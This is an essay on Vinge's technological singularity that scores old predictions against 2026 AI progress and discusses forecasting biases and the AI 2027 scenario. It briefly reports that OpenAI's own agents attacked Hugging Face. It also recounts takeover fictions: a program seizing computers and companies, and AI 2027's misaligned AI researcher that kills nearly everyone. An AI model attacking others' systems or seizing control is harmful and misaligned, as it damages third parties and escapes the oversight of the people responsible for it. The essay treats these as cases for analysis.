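In Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), people have more than enough goods and can return from death by restoring a backup of their minds. They still compete fiercely for control of the rides at a Disney park and for reputation, which has replaced money. In both novels, skills, status or power, not faith, separate the winners from the losers, so the winners resemble an economic class more than the "chosen few" of the religious comparison.

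Thelot makes the same point about real plans. People would need the right technology to enter the "Techno-Rapture", and most of its promoters are rich Western men. Kurzweil answers that prices fall. Williams gives the example of video recorders, which only some people could afford at first but many later bought, and adds that the gap in access between rich and poor narrows as costs decline. This is a reasonable answer for gadgets, but it does not address ownership, which is what leaves the refugees on Saturn in *Accelerando* so vulnerable.

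Geraci thinks such stories spread the hope of uploading even when they show it going wrong, because readers get used to the idea. That may be true of some readers, and Stross complained that it was true of his own. But a familiar idea is also easier to criticise, and MacLeod's joke has probably done more than any scholarly article to make people suspicious of uploading.

### Technical change as fate

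In apocalyptic belief, God has already decided what will happen. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find a similar sense of fate in theories of technology. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil traces his own law back to the beginning of the universe and calls the singularity our "destiny".

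Fisher and Severini call people who think such a transformation is certain "strong transformationalists", and those who think it only likely "weak" ones. They put Vinge in the strong group because he argued that competition would make the event unavoidable. This fits some of his writing, but in the same essay he said people could have some influence over how the event begins, and in *A Deepness in the Sky* he imagined a civilisation where it never happens.

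The weak position may owe more to the strong one than it appears to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of those surveyed replied, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Those who replied may have been the ones who already took the idea seriously.

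Sceptics can also treat a curve as inevitable. Theodore Modis, who regards the S-curve as a natural law of growth, used one in 2005 to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini report that internet use in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent. They also blame historians and social scientists for dismissing such long-term questions and leaving them to people in the technology industry.

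Their most important argument is that believing an event is inevitable can help bring it about. If companies and governments are sure that a rival will build a superhuman machine, each has a reason to build it first. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause shows how this can work. Belief alone is not enough, because racing can't produce a machine that is impossible to build. Belief can also have the opposite effect, as when Amodei called for a slower pace because he believed that machines were starting to improve themselves.

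### Attention to present harms

Such predictions can also attract public money. When the US Congress debated a nanotechnology bill in 2003, it invited Kurzweil to speak, and he described humans as a species that always seeks to go beyond its limits. Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. That probably gives them too much credit, since many ordinary scientists and companies wanted the money too.

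Thelot objects on political grounds that "the promise of digital heaven obscures the realities of terrestrial hell". Facial recognition misidentifies black people, police software adds to cycles of imprisonment, and automated hiring excludes disabled applicants. According to Fisher and Severini, the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and trace enthusiasm for superhuman AI to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. If they are right about where the enthusiasm comes from, that is a good reason to examine who gains from the technology, but it doesn't settle whether the technology will work.

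Enthusiasts reply that future technology will solve many of today's problems. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found on a NASA site in California, promised to train leaders to meet "humanity's grand challenges", and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Future solutions do little for someone whom the police wrongly arrest this year because of a faulty match.

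A better reply from people who worry about superhuman AI is that some of the same measures would help with both problems. An outside auditor with access to a company's systems could test a hiring program for bias and an AI agent for its willingness to break into other people's computers. Such break-ins have also been a present harm since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The two causes may still compete for politicians' limited time, but the critics would have to show that the hours now spent on superhuman machines would otherwise go to facial recognition and hiring software rather than to some unrelated subject.

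## How have the predictions turned out?

People can check Vinge's prediction because he gave dates, and he explains why in the 1993 essay. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. If people keep renewing a promise of "within thirty years", the deadline never arrives, so Vinge named 2005 and 2030.

### The dates

Nothing known in December 2026 surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension, as Vinge's singularity requires. That gives this score:

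| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Clemmensen | A superintelligence on the internet | May 2006 | Missed |
| Moravec | Supercomputers with human-level intelligence | 2010 | Missed; he later chose 2040 |
| Vinge, abstract | The technical means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed on most readings |
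| Kurzweil | Machines that can do everything a human can | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Vinge, main text | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |
| Broderick | The Spike | About 2050, perhaps 2030 (in 1998, perhaps 2020) | Not yet due; his earliest date has passed |

The thirty years in Vinge's abstract ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. METR later estimated that GPT-4 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. Someone might still defend the prediction by arguing that the means existed and only the right program was missing, but if "means" includes hardware for which nobody has the program, no date could prove Vinge wrong. Yudkowsky already considered the computers of 1998 sufficient. In the discussion that Finney and colleagues took part in, he thought he could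 build a superhuman intelligence in about ten years with a large share of the internet of the time, and announced that "We passed the point of no return in 1996."

Most of Vinge's window, from 2005 to 2030, has passed, but four years remain. Suppose that in 1993 he had given a 5 per cent chance to a date before 2005, 90 per cent to the 26 years of the window, spread evenly, and 5 per cent to a later date or never. After 22 of those years without a singularity, the last four would account for about 14 of the original percentage points, against 5 for later or never. His prediction would still have about a 73 per cent chance of being right, but the chance that it was too early would have risen from 5 to 27 per cent. That chance would have risen less if he had thought the later years more likely from the start.

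Kurzweil's main dates are also still in the future, but one point on his price curve can now be checked. His formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card with a list price of about $1,600 that year, performs about 8 × 10^13 in ordinary arithmetic, so $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13. The formula reaches that level in 2015. The card is several times faster at the less precise arithmetic AI programs use, which closes part of the gap. AI companies could spend billions of dollars on large machines, so they did not wait for cheap ones. They trained their models mainly on text, which Kurzweil had suggested as a possibility, and did not use the nanobots he preferred.

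### The signs Vinge expected

Vinge thought sceptics about machine minds would get favourable press coverage until hardware matched the brain. By Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second, the largest supercomputers reached that point in about 2011, but sceptics remained popular long afterwards. According to the Long Now Foundation (2004), shortly before Vinge's window opened, the novelist Bruce Sterling called the singularity an end-of-history notion that was "showing its age", because it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. The foundation's summary adds that the idea had no business model. It has one now, and Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that Anthropic was selling shares to the public that day. Newspapers still quote sceptics in 2026, but many sceptics now argue about whether superhuman machines have arrived rather than whether anyone could build them.

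Another sign was that ideas would spread faster. When Vinge began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. His own idea spread more slowly. He expected the singularity to become more prominent until everyone had heard of it, and this has more or less happened, but it took some forty years from the *Omni* column. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman recalling that he and his friends used to discuss it at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way".

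Vinge had also heard comic book writers worry about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. It now can for still pictures. VentureBeat's editors used Midjourney, an image generator, to illustrate *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) with a chrome robot holding open a doorway to a galaxy.

Vinge's most important sign was that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work. A shrinking elite would do all the truly productive work, and predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. The automation has begun, most obviously in programming, but the unemployment is harder to find. ABC News mentions thousands of job cuts attributed to AI in industries from technology to airlines, but companies have reasons to blame AI rather than falling sales. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*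 quotes the scientist Gary Marcus on employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) offers better evidence. It found no general loss of work, but in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This gap is compatible with Vinge's shrinking elite, since beginners would be the first to drop out of it, but so far it affects one age group in some occupations.

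Vinge proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and these soon took place. In 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten him, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players used computers. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament for such teams, ahead of grandmasters. For some years, a person and a program together played better than either alone. Then the programs became so strong that a human partner could add very little.

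Mathematics may now be at the stage chess had reached in 2005. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old high school student has been solving combinatorics problems with AI programs she runs from her laptop, and that people still choose the questions, supply the first strategies and make sense of the answers. Vinge thought intelligence amplification was an easier route than AI, and in chess it was ahead for a while. If research follows the same course as chess, people will be useful members of the team for only a few years. They may remain useful for longer, because research has no fixed rules or final score.

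Vinge's last sign was surprise among researchers. They have had smaller surprises, such as OpenAI's discovery that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) mentions another, Anthropic's discovery of an internal workspace in Claude that emerged during training without anyone designing it, though the company cautions that this is not evidence of consciousness. But Vinge meant surprise at the arrival of the superhuman mind, and AI companies now announce its approach, though the exact timing might still surprise them.

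### The 2025 of *Rainbows End*

In his 2006 novel *Rainbows End*, Vinge forecast life in 2025, a year that has now passed. Doctors in 2025 could not restore an Alzheimer's patient as they restore Robert Gu in the novel, and the newest drugs only slowed the decline a little. A few companies sold glasses that overlay images on the world, but most people still used their phones instead.

One of the book's stranger details, a project that shreds a university library's printed volumes in order to scan them, came close to the truth. In June 2025, a federal judge described how Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the originals away. The company was building a library for several purposes, including training its models.

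Vinge's least accurate prediction was about conversation with machines. In the novel, the conspirators have to guess what Rabbit is, but by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were knowingly talking to AI programs. He expected too much progress in medicine and displays, and too little in conversational AI, the technology closest to his main subject. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, suggested that the novel might illustrate how the internet helps ordinary people act more wisely than their elites, depending on how one views its "incipiently transhuman players". Few people would say the internet of 2025 does this.

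### Reasons to expect no singularity

Vinge also described what people should see if no singularity was coming. In that case, he wrote in his 1993 essay, hardware curves would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer automate the design of such complex machines. People would own some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, after decades of growth, but because of heat rather than design complexity. Manufacturers kept adding transistors and put more processors on each chip to work in parallel, which suits AI programs very well.

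In September 1998, in a message to the list that Finney and colleagues were writing for, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes as though he were betting on them, while calling such a bet "really foolish". From most to least probable, he listed:

1. a very hard takeoff through fine-grained distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small connected processors;
2. no singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
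3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually form a single global organism.

The name Metaman comes from a 1993 book by Gregory Stock. Vinge expected this version of the Singularity to be very gentle, and recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference telling him it had happened centuries ago.

After these he wrote only an ellipsis. The ranking has not done well so far, because it does not name the route that has gone furthest, in which researchers deliberately build an AI. They do this in a small number of enormous data centres, which is nearly the opposite of fine-grained distribution. Vinge did consider AI in the same message, and gave it a "high possibility of a hard takeoff".

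Vinge devoted much of his 2007 talk to the second possibility, which he called the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, programmers would go on writing software by hand, and projects to exploit more powerful hardware would fail so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Fully automatic systems would fail worst of all. Human flight controllers occasionally steer two aircraft into each other, but a software bug could bring a dozen to the same point. Buyers would then lose interest in better chips, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would end without reaching any physical barrier. Vinge imagined that by 2040, nerds in old people's homes would be wandering around asking where the Singularity was.

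Almost none of this describes 2026. Programs write much of the new software, and demand for advanced chips is enormous. Zvi's news for one week in November includes something that slightly resembles Vinge's story, as several organisations blamed breakdowns on AI that had overloaded their systems or on the rush to install security fixes. Such failures would fit the story only if they led companies to buy fewer chips, and there is little sign of that.

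If people survived the Age of Failed Dreams, Vinge saw three long-term possibilities. In "A Return to MADness", the nuclear powers go back to threatening each other with mutual assured destruction, and environmental stress makes war more likely. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone becomes comfortable, and people have thousands of years to catch up with discoveries they missed. In "The Wheel of Time", which he feared was much more plausible, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought self-sufficient settlements in space were the best protection against all these dangers. The scenarios cover thousands of years, so nobody can score them yet.

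Vinge still thought the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". Because he excluded catastrophes, a nuclear war in 2028 would stop the singularity without proving him wrong. He also doubted that the singularity itself would be safe. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he expected mature AIs to keep people as a backup, since people can function without a network. But he said there would first be "about four hours" when AIs were clever enough to exterminate people and not yet wise enough to keep them.

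### What AI can do at the end of 2026

METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and roughly twelve hours for the best model of early 2026, a 180-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings in about two years. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours.

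If the trend continues, models would reach year-long tasks within Vinge's window. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the measure doubles every four to four and a half months, which would bring year-long tasks in the second half of 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would arrive in the spring of 2030. But a model that succeeds half the time at well-defined tasks is not superhuman, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue.

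In November 2026, according to VentureBeat, within ten days AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. A day later, Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, called the proof "claimed" and added that Anthropic and OpenAI had posted, five hours apart, rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation. Both descriptions of the Riemann proof can be correct, because a computer can check that every step follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means.

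In July, Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the 2026 Fields Medal, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would offer new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible. If these proofs hold up, Tsimerman looks right about the first part. They are weaker evidence that AI can offer insightful definitions, because people had posed these problems long before.

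Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, infers that AI will soon automate AI research because such research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). His inference depends on the assumption that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, deny that there is any "single ladder" for people and machines to climb. They argue that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

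Their second point is getting weaker. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions. The best AI scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up. But AI abilities remain uneven. In December, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5.

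### Has it already begun?

Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was only in the "foothills" of the singularity. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in March that human-level AI already existed, but The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

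Altman had been more careful in writing. Shivam notes that Altman's June 2025 essay described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code without help. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked whether he thought the singularity had arrived, replied, "No, and nor does Altman." Altman himself forecast that AI would not do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research until March 2028.

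Russell is right by Vinge's definition, because the singularity requires superhuman minds and Altman was describing fast progress towards them. But Vinge expected people to disagree about when a soft takeoff had started, so Altman's date might eventually turn out to be a reasonable one. Bostrom compared entering the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller notices no change on crossing the horizon. If that is right, nobody living through the period, including Altman, can tell whether his claim is true.

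Some of the other objections apply to definitions other than Vinge's. The economist Ajay Agrawal argued that AI systems "do not want anything", which matters if one fears that they will rebel, but Vinge's definition does not mention wants. Marcus replied that people can still switch the machines off, which is a good answer to the claim that they are out of control, but a superhuman mind would still be superhuman if people could switch it off. Bostrom's more technical objection does apply to Vinge's definition. Current models cannot go on learning from experience, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A system with that limitation would not surpass humans in every dimension, even if it proved many theorems.

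TechCentral found two South African experts who agree that the test for the singularity is whether AI can improve itself, but disagree about the result. Steven Boykey Sidley thinks the singularity has started because Claude will write the next Claude, with people playing only a minor part. The computer scientist Benjamin Rosman does not accept this. METR's estimate that AI has helped to double Anthropic's pace gives Sidley some support, but people at the company still play more than a minor part. In July, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 per cent chance of announcing human-level AI by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*.

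### When forecasters expect it

If the shortest forecasts are right, Vinge's prediction will come true before his deadline. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Zvi thought that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but said that they also might not. Marcus, by contrast, does not expect a singularity this decade.

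Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026, the typical forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first fully general one. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and people with unusually good forecasting records about a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of them would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the other group's was 2047.

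Both sets of forecasts predate the autumn's results, and the institute thinks its typical expert has substantially underestimated progress on benchmarks. The forecasts are for human-level AI, so the event Vinge predicted would come later, unless the step from human to superhuman is as short as he believed. Even if that step took no time, his prediction would be about two years too early by the Metaculus date and about twenty years too early by the forecast of the institute's experts.

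## Are these stories of use to forecasters?

Vinge gave dates in his essays, so people can check whether his forecasts were right. Stories are harder to check, but they may have influenced events. Some people who went on to build AI, or to warn against it, name such books among their reasons.

### What the books did to their readers

Yudkowsky (1998) gives the fullest account, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and read on page 47 that the creation of greater minds would bring history to "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Within months he published his own essay on the subject, though he says he got large parts of it wrong.

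The sentence on page 47 comes from Vinge's commentary on "Bookworm, Run!", not from one of the stories. In the commentary, he explains why he could not write a sequel about a human. Yudkowsky picked up the book for its stories, but a few lines of plain argument changed his plans.

The same books affected other readers less. That December, Yudkowsky (1998) posted that Vinge's collection had changed his life at 16, and joked that people had to read it after two other books, in the correct order. Damien Sullivan replied that he had read all three in a different order and was not as radical as Yudkowsky.

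Others in the field name different books. Shane Legg of DeepMind has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him around 2001 that human-level AI might be only a few decades away. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live comfortably among machine minds far greater than their own. In 2018 Elon Musk called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks describes, and Dario Amodei discusses a Banks novel at the end of a 2024 essay.

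None of this is evidence that the books are right. Yudkowsky noticed that his new dream had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires", since he had been sure that superhuman minds would be ethical and would therefore upgrade him. In his 1998 replies, Vinge similarly suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. He also warned that calling an event both good and inevitable has helped many ideologies spread, though he allowed that such claims are sometimes true.

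Fisher and Severini argue that even experts' disagreements about the long-term future of AI rest largely on metaphors and beliefs about history, because nobody can inspect a machine that does not exist yet. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who attributed his fears partly to being "mildly depressed".

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky, whose career began with a book of stories, wrote the best-known argument against reasoning from them. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* is about people who bring up the *Terminator* films as soon as they hear of advanced AI. Though they don't believe the films, they treat them as a historical case, as if the war with the machines had happened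 on another planet and might happen again here.

Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's visions is that people stop using their own imaginations. He also objects that a story cannot express uncertainty. He parodies a novelist who tries by giving the hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. He says the author can never say "I don't know", even though a character may be ignorant. Vinge came closer to saying it than most authors. He never confirms where humanity went in *Marooned in Realtime* and leaves Rabbit's nature open in *Rainbows End*, but he still had to settle thousands of other details that a forecaster would have left blank.

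Authors also choose futures that make good plots. The essay quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody films the sudden extinction of humankind, although it may be much more probable than a victory over invading robots. Vinge said of hard takeoffs that there were "lots of fun stories here", but few that anyone would want to be part of. A novel also needs characters readers can follow, so people, or minds much like theirs, usually survive for most of the book. Counting the novels in which humanity survives would therefore measure what plots need rather than humanity's chances.

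A subtler problem is that a story can influence which question forecasters ask. Suppose there are 2^100 possible futures and only one is correct. Each bit of evidence halves the number of remaining candidates, so it takes 98 bits to narrow them to four and two more to identify the correct one. Anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the first 98 bits, which are nearly all of the evidence needed.

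Yudkowsky once caught himself treating one of Vinge's novels as evidence. In a discussion of links between brains and computers, someone pointed out that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, did not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç was fictional. Vinge had chosen to write him that way, which might or might not reflect what Vinge expected. That choice deserves a little weight, but Vinge also published his expectations in essays, where readers don't have to guess which details he meant.

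### Why detail persuades

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured how far a plausible story can distort a forecast. They asked students at the University of British Columbia and 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Some saw only the event, and others saw the same event with a possible cause.

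| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | A Californian earthquake | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Professionals | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Professionals | 0.22% | 0.36% |

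The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average. In every row the longer description got the higher figure, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Every future with both an invasion and a diplomatic break includes a diplomatic break, so the break alone must be at least as probable.

The professionals have a partial defence. Each of them saw only one version, and the one about Poland described a way for relations to break down that the other group may have overlooked. If so, the Poland group's higher figure was reasonable and the other group's was too low. But a reader of a single novel, like the Poland group, sees one vivid route to the outcome and has nothing to compare it with. *Burdensome Details*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, warns that futurists could therefore win belief with "unconscionably plausible and detailed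 future histories".

Clemmensen's tale of the student at MIT shows how quickly the odds fall. It has at least five steps: the student's program works, it improves itself, it takes over the campus computers, it spreads across the Web, and it gains control of companies by the end of the trading day. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, which is generous. The whole story then has a probability of

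0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The story is unlikely even though each of its steps is likely. Tversky and Kahneman found that this kind of mistake is less common when people are asked for counts instead of percentages. In a question about a health survey, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at any age. When the question asked how many men out of 100, only 25 per cent made the mistake, and only 11 per cent did when they first had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A forecaster can use counts in the same way for the story about the student. Of 100 imagined futures, the first step happens in 80, the first two in 64, the first three in 51, the first four in 41 and all five in 33.

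In some of the remaining 67 futures, a superhuman mind arrives by another route, such as a government laboratory or a gradual improvement of human brains. If that happens in 20 of them, a superhuman mind arrives in 53 of the 100 futures, which makes it more likely than not even though the story is probably false. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to overlook outcomes like this, which can come about in many ways that are each unlikely. A weak step in a singularity novel is therefore a poor objection to the singularity, even if it is a good objection to the novel's story.

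### Using a story without believing it

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could help forecasters by stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, as long as nobody used them as the main way to judge probability.

Writing a story can also reveal an assumption that its author did not know he was making. Science fiction writers had long assumed that machines would improve for centuries while people remained the most intelligent beings. Vinge realized that he had assumed this too only when he tried to continue "Bookworm, Run!" and could not. Plotting a trend line for computing power would not have shown him the problem, because it does not require working out what characters would do.

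Fiction can also give people words for something before anyone can measure it. In 1981, years before most people had heard of the internet, "True Names" described what could happen to people who lived online under false names if somebody learned their real ones. Vinge's two essays contain little about how a machine might pick up unwanted goals from its training, so Noah Smith is too generous when he claims in *Go read some Vernor Vinge* that they contain basically all of the concepts AI engineers argue about today. Still, METR's study of Anthropic in 2026 put numbers on a question that Good and Vinge had asked decades earlier.

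Vinge himself recommended scenarios over predictions. In his April 2005 talk, under the heading "Defending against Futurology Foolishness", Vinge told programmers not to trust any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. They should work out several credible futures and watch for signs of each. His model was the work on oil prices by the founders of the consulting firm Global Business Network. Some of them had been planners at Shell, which had considered a sharp rise in prices before the crisis of 1973. Vinge admitted that a handful of scenarios could not cover every surprise, and hoped only that they would leave people more flexible than a bet on one future. He offered four, and matched them with fiction where he could:

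| Scenario | What happens to computer hardware | Related fiction |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | It improves, then fails catastrophically | S. M. Stirling's *Dies the Fire*, Hannes Alfvén's *The End of Man?* |
| Legacy Software Forever | It improves, then levels off | *A Deepness in the Sky* |
| The Technological Singularity | It improves for long enough to produce our successors | *Accelerando* and many others |
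| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | It improves for at least a few more years | No exact match, though it is in the background of *Rainbows End* |

In the first scenario, the method led Vinge to a precaution worth taking even though he could not put a probability on the risk. Cheap chips were going into almost everything, and he worried that so many similar parts might all fail together, for instance after an electromagnetic pulse. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build electronics without semiconductors, because he thought they might save civilisation even if they would not save many lives.

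Comparing scenarios also shows which signs are worth watching. In 1998 Vinge pointed out that disastrous software projects would be poor evidence of a coming stall in progress, because some would also occur on the way to a singularity. He thought programmers' methods would be more informative. He would bet on a stall if they kept engineering software step by step, but would expect the singularity if the most powerful systems came from looser, more biological methods.

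To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a forecaster thinks a stall and a singularity equally likely. If disasters have an 80 per cent chance of occurring before a stall and a 70 per cent chance before a singularity, seeing them raises the probability of a stall only from 50 to 53 per cent. If biological methods have an 80 per cent chance of appearing before a singularity and a 20 per cent chance before a stall, seeing them raises the probability of a singularity from 50 to 80 per cent. Vinge's sign has appeared, since companies now train their language models on examples instead of writing out the rules. How much that should count depends on how likely the sign was to appear before a stall, which nobody knows.

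Sandberg told the Extropians' list in 1996 that scenario planners normally don't estimate probabilities, because they mean their scenarios as learning tools or cautionary tales. He had discussed a set of five scenarios, only one of which depended on a single powerful event. One participant thought that scenario the most realistic, while an economist thought it less likely than the others. Planners can leave that dispute open if the same precautions make sense either way, but forecasters have to give a probability.

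In the 1998 symposium, Mitchell Porter proposed a way to find the scenarios that nobody has written. He would collect every account of the singularity, including those where it never happens, and list the questions on which they differ. Each question becomes one axis of a matrix, and each cell is one combination of answers. Vinge liked the idea, and remarked that for a science fiction writer almost every cell would have stories in it. With three questions, some of the works in the earlier sections fall roughly as follows:

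| What becomes superhuman, and how fast | One mind or group dominates | Many minds compete |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, within days | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | – |
| Machines, over decades | Perhaps *Transcension* | *Accelerando* |
| Changed people, quickly | *Blood Music* | *The Stone Canal* |
| Changed people, over decades | – | "The Gentle Seduction" |

One of the empty cells represents a future in which a small group of enhanced people slowly pulls ahead of everyone else, as Vinge's reviewer feared in 1993. An empty cell is not evidence of how likely a future is. This one may be empty only because the story would have a slow plot, so planners have good reason to consider that future.

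### How well do science fiction writers predict?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether anyone could foresee technology decades ahead. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he explains why he asked the consultancy Arb Research to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three had thought seriously about developments somewhat like advances in AI, and they were not famous merely because their predictions had come true. The second condition matters because studying only people known for correct predictions would make forecasting look more reliable than it is.

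Arb's researchers took predictions from the three men's non-fiction and judged whether each had come true. They also rated how hard each one had been to make, from things already common knowledge to things no existing trend suggested. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Heinlein scored worst. Many old predictions are vague, so scoring them involves a good deal of judgement. The programmer Dan Luu has disputed favourable verdicts of this kind in his own analysis.

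The study tested the novelists' opinions but not their novels. Asimov, at least, would have thought that fair. Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* reports that he said he could not predict the future, and cited his story "Everest", in which nobody ever conquers the mountain, as proof. By the time a magazine printed it in 1953, Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had already reached the summit.

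### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a more direct test, because its writers offered the story as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They wrote it one period at a time, each time asking what would most plausibly come next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and took comments from more than a hundred readers. Separate papers set out the reasoning on dates, computing power and other subjects.

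The story follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain. By early 2026 AI has made the company's research on algorithms 50 per cent faster, and by January 2027 three times as fast. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February. In March the company has a superhuman AI programmer, and by September it has an AI researcher that is better than any human but does not share its makers' goals. The story then has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, and a small committee ends up in control of an obedient superintelligence.

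*AI 2027* has two endings, as a scenario-planning exercise might, but they share everything up to autumn 2027 and so offer no alternative to the dates. The title has a similar fault, because it gives only one year. At publication, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and some of his colleagues' medians were later. *AI 2027* explains in a note, but not in its title, that the most likely single year can still be unlikely.

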